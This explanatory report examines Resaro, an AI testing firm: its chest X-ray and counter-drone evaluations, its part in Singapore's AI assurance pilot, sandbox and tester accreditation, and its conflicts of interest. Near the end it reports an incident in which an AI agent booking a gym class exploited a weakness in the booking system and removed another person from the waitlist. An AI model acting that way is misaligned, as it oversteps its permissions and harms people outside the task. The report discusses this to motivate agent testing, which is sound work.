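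National Healthcare Group, which runs public clinics and hospitals in Singapore, wanted to shorten the wait for chest X-ray results at its polyclinics, where patients had to stay until a radiologist had read the image. It proposed using Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial AI product, to sort normal X-rays from abnormal ones, and asked Resaro whether this was feasible. Resaro has described a primary-care triage project and a chest X-ray project in separate publications, but the two are almost certainly the same project because their details match so closely.

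According to *Evaluating the use of AI in the deployment setting*, Resaro compared the software with a practising radiologist and recommended settings for the threshold, the score above which the software flags an X-ray as abnormal. Lowering the threshold reduces missed findings but causes more false alarms, each of which keeps a healthy patient waiting for a radiologist.

*Evaluating the Performance & Robustness of an AI System*, which the OECD listed in December 2024, describes the method in more detail. Resaro used X-rays from Singapore healthcare facilities and reweighted the results to match the patients the clinics would expect to see. It found no gender bias, but performance differed between age groups, and Resaro recommended further study of the cause. The software performed well with most kinds of image damage and less well with some. Resaro suggested filtering out badly degraded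 images. It did not publish accuracy figures, the number of X-rays or the size of the age differences.

Doctors involved in the programme have since published their own tests of different thresholds on 816 X-rays (Sim et al., 2026). Lowering the threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 raised sensitivity, the share of abnormal X-rays that the software caught, from 87.3% to 93.2%, so it would miss about seven of every 100 abnormal X-rays instead of thirteen. At the lower threshold, specificity, the share of normal X-rays it correctly passed, was 71.7%, so it would wrongly flag about 28 of every 100 normal X-rays.

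Their abstract does not mention Resaro, so it is unclear whether the 0.10 threshold came from Resaro's recommendation. There is at least a personal link through Tan Cher Heng, the healthcare group's research chief, who praised Resaro's "thorough testing" and co-wrote a later study of the pilot.

*Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) reports that study's interviews with 20 doctors at the pilot clinic. The software had flagged 69.8% of 587 X-rays as abnormal between May and July 2025, and doctors complained that it "overcalled" some findings. Some doctors were willing to use the software only because a radiologist still read every X-ray.

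The software was slightly less accurate in use than in the threshold study, with 90.9% sensitivity and 66.9% specificity, according to National Healthcare Group's *Reducing Time to Clinical Decision (TCD) after Chest X-Ray in NHGP* (2025). But the average time to a clinical decision fell by 12 minutes, or 36.2%, and the group saw no increase in the share of patients called back.

How often a flag is correct also depends on how common abnormalities are among patients. At the sensitivity and specificity in the threshold study, about 77% of flagged X-rays would be abnormal if half of all patients had an abnormality, but only about 45% would be if one in five did. Resaro's reweighting was meant to account for this, and Resaro rightly warned that others should check the assumptions behind it as more clinics adopted the software.

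The X-ray project appears again in the May 2026 report by Partnership on AI and Resaro, also without figures. The contents page lists a different case in its place, "Maritime Surveillance for Public Safety", but the report has no results for maritime surveillance. Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* also mentions a public safety case. Perhaps the partners replaced the maritime case late in the editing and forgot to update the contents page.

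### Search assistant and counter-drone work

Resaro lists an article called *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*. The title gives no client, date or result, so the listing is evidence only that Resaro has written about such a test.

The counter-drone work is better described. In *Assuring trustworthy computer vision for rapid counter-drone system testing and deployment*, Arnaudov, Chua and colleagues propose a way to test software that spots and tracks drones in images. They set criteria for building reference datasets, including a way to define targets that are hard to detect, and provide checklists to complete before deployment. A military buyer could then compare models on the same difficult images instead of relying on an average score, which can hide poor performance on the small, distant drones that a defender most needs to find. The paper mainly contributes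 a testing method, so it is not evidence that any particular counter-drone system works.

### How much of the evidence is public?

| System tested | Account published | Client named | Amount tested | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testimonial tool | 2024 | GovTech | 3,520 testimonials | Significance tests for gender and race |
| Facial recognition | 2024 | No | Not given | General trade-offs |
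| Chest X-ray software | 2024 | National Healthcare Group | Not given | General findings |
| Deepfake detectors | December 2024 or later | No client | 399 videos | AUC and other error measures |
| FinMate | 2025 | Tookitaki | 400 summaries, 300 queries | No scores |
| Crime statistics chatbot | 2026 | Baden-Württemberg's interior ministry | Not given | No grades |
| Legal research assistant | 2026 | No | Not given | "High" and "low" only |

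The most detailed error rates come from the deepfake project, the only one in the table without a client. Confidentiality probably explains much of the difference, since a vendor may not want competitors to see its failures and a police force may not want criminals to see them. Resaro's more recent accounts are no more open, and its 2026 cases include fewer numbers than the 2024 testimonial audit.

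Resaro seldom names a client alongside an unfavourable result. It did not name the operator of the legal assistant with the poor search function. In the X-ray project, it named National Healthcare Group and Lunit in an article that reported no faults. It described the age differences and the trouble with damaged images in a separate case study, without naming either organisation. A hospital considering Lunit's product would have had to work out that both described the same project. The exception is GovTech, which wrote openly about the invented details in its own tool's drafts.

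Nobody appears to have repeated any of Resaro's tests for clients and published the results. National Healthcare Group's figures from the pilot come closest, but Resaro gave no accuracy figures to compare them with. The deepfake test would be the easiest to repeat because the detectors, videos and benchmarking software are all public. Its results also have some outside support. DeepAction's creators had already trained a simple classifier on CLIP's features and identified about 85% of frames correctly, and Resaro got 85% when it retrained CLIP's final layer.

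## What is Resaro's part in Singapore's AI testing programmes, and how independent is it?

Singapore is trying to build a market for AI testing through the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA. The foundation first offered free testing software, then paired companies with outside testers, and in October 2026 began accrediting the testers. Resaro took part at each stage and is one of the first five accredited firms. But it has close ties to some of the bodies that vouch for it, which complicates its claim of independence.

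Resaro is a founding, premier-tier member of the foundation and has done engineering work for it. The foundation's first toolkit, AI Verify, runs standard tests on conventional models, such as those that sort images into categories. Resaro reports that it contributed new testing algorithms to version 2.0 and made the software easier to install. Resaro also tried out early versions of Project Moonshot, the foundation's toolkit for language models. Shameek Kundu, then the foundation's executive director, called Resaro "a fantastic source of insights around AI assurance and testing".

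### The 2025 pilot

In February 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 testing firms. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* explains the reasoning. Most AI testing had focused on the safety of the underlying models. But a hospital or bank connects a model to its own records and older software, which adds places where something can go wrong. A hospital can also tolerate far fewer invented answers than a staff helpdesk can.

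The ground rules therefore required each application to be live or about to go live. The tester had to examine the whole application, not just its language model, and reviewing a company's paperwork did not count as testing. The tester also had to be a different organisation from the one that built or used the application.

Resaro tested two of the 17 applications. One was Tookitaki's anti-money-laundering assistant. The other belonged to the drug company MSD, and the AI Verify Foundation lists its use only as "Confidential".

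Deciding what to test was difficult. Most deployers cared about accuracy and robustness, rules specific to their line of work, and harmful content. Testers rarely used ready-made benchmark questions, except to check for harmful content in applications open to the public. Nobody had suitable test data ready, so people and AI models had to write it. To mark the answers, testers mostly used human reviewers or a second language model, and many participants warned that this model needed checking too.

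The AI Verify Foundation also advised testers to look at the steps inside an application, because the final answer may not show where a fault began. Resaro later found a fault this way when it tested a legal research assistant.

Of the 17 applications behind these lessons, 12 served an organisation's own staff, and in 12 a person checked or approved what the AI did. Few were agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks themselves. The pilot is therefore better evidence about testing AI office assistants than about testing AI that acts on its own.

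### The sandbox

The foundation and IMDA turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact*. That total probably includes the pilot's 17 applications, since the latest group had 13.

Resaro's application in the latest group was a legal research tool from the Singapore Academy of Law. This makes it more likely that the academy's tool is the unnamed legal assistant in the May 2026 report by Resaro and Partnership on AI.

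### Accreditation

By 2026 companies still had no easy way to judge AI testers. EDB (2026), Singapore's economic development agency, reported that there was no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm and that specialist technical testers were in short supply. Participants in the pilot had asked for an accreditation scheme. On 18 May 2026 Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP).

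At that point the foundation named six firms that had shown interest: AIDX, Asenion, Knovel Engineering, PwC, Resaro and Vulcan. None had accreditation yet, because the scheme was not due to open until the third quarter. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reported that it launched on 14 October 2026 and that the first accredited group included all six except Asenion, which may not have applied. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, encouraged more experienced testing firms to come forward.

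All five had already tested applications in the pilot or the sandbox:

| Accredited firm | Applications in the 2025 pilot | Applications in the sandbox group of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AIDX | 3 (one shared with Aiquris) | 3 |
| Knovel Engineering | 1 | 3 |
| PwC | 2 | 0 |
| Resaro | 2 | 1 |
| Vulcan | 1 | 2 |

The five accredited firms tested 18 of these 30 applications between them. Resaro is an established participant but not the busiest. The foundation had a chance to see all five at work before it accredited them, which is reassuring about their competence, but it also means that the first group included no newcomers.

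Before accrediting a firm, the foundation checks the testing services the firm claims to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. It also looks at the firm's track record, finances and capacity to do the work, and asks for a commitment to do business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, after which the firm must apply again.

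Each accreditation covers particular testing skills and risks. The launch announcements did not give the scope of Resaro's accreditation, so a customer should ask for it. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* invites companies that sell technical testing of generative AI as a service, "not just testing product". On those terms, Resaro's accreditation would not cover its work on facial recognition, chest X-rays or drone detection, none of which involves generative AI, so a defence agency choosing someone to test a drone detector should give the accreditation little weight. It also would not cover tests that a customer's engineers run themselves on Resaro's platform.

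The foundation also warns that an accredited tester's report does not guarantee safety or cover later changes to the system, and that the deployer still has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

On the day of the launch, IMDA also released a second starter kit, for testing AI agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes one of the incidents that Ng cited, in which a user asked an agent to book a gym class, and the agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A tester who checked only whether the agent had booked the class might have passed the agent. Under the new kit, testers therefore examine which tools an agent used, what information it read and whether it kept to its permissions. Accreditation for testing chatbots does not show that a firm can run these checks.

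### Why few companies buy outside tests

Accredited testers are of little use if nobody hires them. Resaro has worked on this problem with Partnership on AI, which has more than 140 member organisations, including Resaro. Hallensleben sits on the working group that advises Partnership on AI's assurance project. The group also includes people from Microsoft, Mozilla, the UK's AI Security Institute and rival assurance firms such as Asenion and Eticas.

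Demand for outside assurance is low. According to Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, companies buy it when regulation, legal liability or their customers push them to, and many do not know what risks their systems carry or what a tester could tell them. Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* adds that regulators' expectations are unclear and that companies worry about exposing proprietary systems to outsiders. Monitoring after launch is the service customers request least.

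At a workshop in Glasgow in March 2026, Partnership on AI asked which measures would do most to raise demand. Of 76 respondents, 46% chose legislation and 41% chose more transparency, through registers of AI uses and reports of incidents. Fewer chose insurance. Insurers could in principle charge less to cover a tested system, but they would need reliable tests to set the discount, so insurance alone is unlikely to create a market for testing.

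People at an AI standards conference are more likely than most to favour rules that require testing. Resaro also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since it would gain customers if governments required companies to buy assurance. The diagnosis could still be right, and the British government reached a similar one about its own market.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market and estimated that they added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It estimated that this could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to adopting AI. But third-party firms made up a relatively small part of the market and faced "numerous barriers to success". Much of the £1.01 billion therefore came from outside third-party assurance, which is Resaro's business.

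In September 2025 the British department was still exploring how to raise the quality of third-party assurance, while a year later Singapore was accrediting individual firms for technical testing. The British roadmap dates from a government that has since left office, so its plans may be dropped.

Other bodies have begun to accredit assurance firms. BSI (2025), the British standards and certification company, won accreditation from the UK's national accreditation body to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. That certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI, so a certified company's chatbot can still give wrong answers. CREST, an international cyber security non-profit, accredits firms that test the security of AI systems, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*. AI TAP is broader than CREST's scheme because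 it also covers reliability, and it is closer to the work Resaro sells than BSI's certificate is.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) considers the longer-term option of turning assurance into a profession with training, certification, codes of conduct and membership bodies. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* describes bodies that would oversee such a profession by keeping a public register, assessing members regularly, hearing complaints, protecting whistleblowers and publishing the outcomes of disciplinary cases. AI TAP has annual renewal and a public list of firms, but its published criteria contain no complaints procedure and no penalties for testers who mislead the public.

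### Testing applications and testing frontier models

Resaro's rivals mostly do the same kind of work, testing whether a particular product does its job. In the pilot, LatticeFlow tested a tool that gives investment insights to bank staff, QuantPi tested an investment research assistant, and Advai tested a service for checking scams and facts.

Evaluators of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, test whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, whatever product it ends up in. Pratt argues that outside assurance is perhaps most important here, because the harm could be irreversible, and that trusted evaluators should test these models before release. Singapore has a separate AI Safety Institute that tests models for safety risks.

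None of Resaro's published tests covers dangers of this kind. A customer service chatbot could earn an A on every indicator even if its underlying model could help someone build a weapon when accessed another way. Agents make these dangers harder to separate from product quality, because an ordinary business agent with internet access may be able to break into other people's systems. Testing an agent properly means checking for harm to outsiders as well as errors in the customer's own work.

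### Temasek on both sides of a partnership

Resaro is independent in the sense that it doesn't build or operate the systems it tests, though a tester can meet that definition and still have a reason to prefer one result over another.

The clearest ownership problem is Resaro's partnership with Temus, a firm of about 500 employees that Temasek also founded. Resaro tests AI systems for Temus's clients, and a low grade could delay a Temus project or lose Temus a client. When Resaro announced the partnership, it described itself as independent and said Temasek had established Temus, but didn't mention that Temasek had founded Resaro too. Temasek discloses the connection on its own website.

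Temasek's current stake in Resaro is not public, so the strength of this conflict is hard to judge. Temasek also has reasons to want honest results. It would gain little from a flattering grade for one Temus project, and its stake in Resaro would lose much of its value if customers stopped trusting the grades.

The Singapore state has other links to Resaro. Temasek is state-owned, IMDA's subsidiary accredits Resaro, and Resaro has tested a tool built by the government's technology agency. These links do not mean that anyone in government interferes with Resaro's tests. But if a government chatbot became controversial in Singapore, critics would more readily believe a tester without them.

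### Who pays for the test

Most third-party testers, including Resaro, take money from organisations with an interest in the result. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* concludes that "financial dependence undermines oversight", citing the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen. Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud there.

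Enron is an extreme case, but the comparison partly fits because Resaro has offered advice and training as well as tests, and it sells a software platform. A client annoyed by a bad grade could stop buying all of them.

How much this matters depends on the client. A company selling an AI product wants a good report to show its customers. A hospital that has not yet chosen a product mostly wants to learn about any faults, and a flattering test would cost it money. The interior ministry in Baden-Württemberg had mixed incentives, because it had reason to fear an embarrassing chatbot before an election but had presumably also put time and money into launching one.

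In the pilot, the foundation paired some deployers with testers, while other deployers and testers found each other. Pairing could reduce a tester's incentive to please its current client if the tester relies on the foundation for its next job, but the tester would then have a reason to stay on good terms with the foundation.

Resaro has set itself a high standard for independence. In a comparison with buying a car, Partnership on AI and Resaro describe the car testers as "entities with no stake in the outcome". A tester that hopes for repeat business from the company it tests has such a stake, even if it never acts on it.

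### Writing the rules and selling the method

Hallensleben chairs the European committee that drafts AI standards and is also a senior executive at Resaro, which sells a way of grading AI. He could see which requirements are coming before his competitors do. A standard might also come to resemble the method its drafters know best, even without bad intent. His two roles are public, which lets others watch for bias but does not remove it. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* lists him under both "Resaro" and "CEN/CENELEC".

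This overlap is common in technical standards, because the people who understand a new technology usually work for companies that sell it. A committee of outsiders would have fewer conflicts but might write worse standards. National standards bodies also vote on European standards, so a chair cannot write one alone. The conflict would be more serious if the standards came to require something that only Resaro's products could supply. ASQI is going through a separate process at ETSI.

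A similar overlap exists in Singapore, where Resaro helped build the AI Verify Foundation's testing tools and the foundation later accredited Resaro. The foundation thanked "industry partners" for their feedback in shaping AI TAP but did not name them, so it is unclear whether Resaro commented on the criteria the foundation then used to assess it.

### How good are the replies?

All of these conflicts of interest come from Resaro's position and would exist however honest its staff were. They are not evidence of biased results. None of Resaro's published accounts shows it changing a grade to suit a client or Temasek, although most leave out the scores an outsider would need to check this. Resaro reported faults in both the legal assistant and GovTech's testimonial tool, which is some evidence against bias.

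A tester can be useful even if its independence is in doubt. In *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*, Teo argued that outside assurers provide independence, add to a company's own abilities and help to find its blind spots. Only the first benefit requires a tester with no ties to anyone. A hospital with no testing staff would still learn a great deal from Resaro's engineers even if it discounted their overall verdict.

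Published methods also help, but only partly. ASQI Engineer is open source, so a rival could rerun a test if it had the questions, the grade boundaries and access to the system. Resaro's clients seldom make those public.

Accreditation is limited evidence of independence, because the published criteria for AI TAP cover technical skill, good standing, finances, operations and business scope, with no separate test of independence. Fion Lee-Madan of Asenion nevertheless said in May 2026 that accreditation lets testing firms prove that "there is independence". The foundation could add a test at the next renewal by asking each firm to declare its owners, its other business with the client and any payment that depends on the result.

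Standards that many countries agree on would do more, because they would leave individual testers less room to choose convenient questions. Singapore has proposed one, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking generative AI and on red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* presents it as a way to make results easier to reproduce and compare. The proposal draws on the sandbox, and so on the experience of Resaro and its competitors, but experts from other countries can challenge the testers' preferences. Even under a good standard, clients could still choose their tester and keep bad results private.
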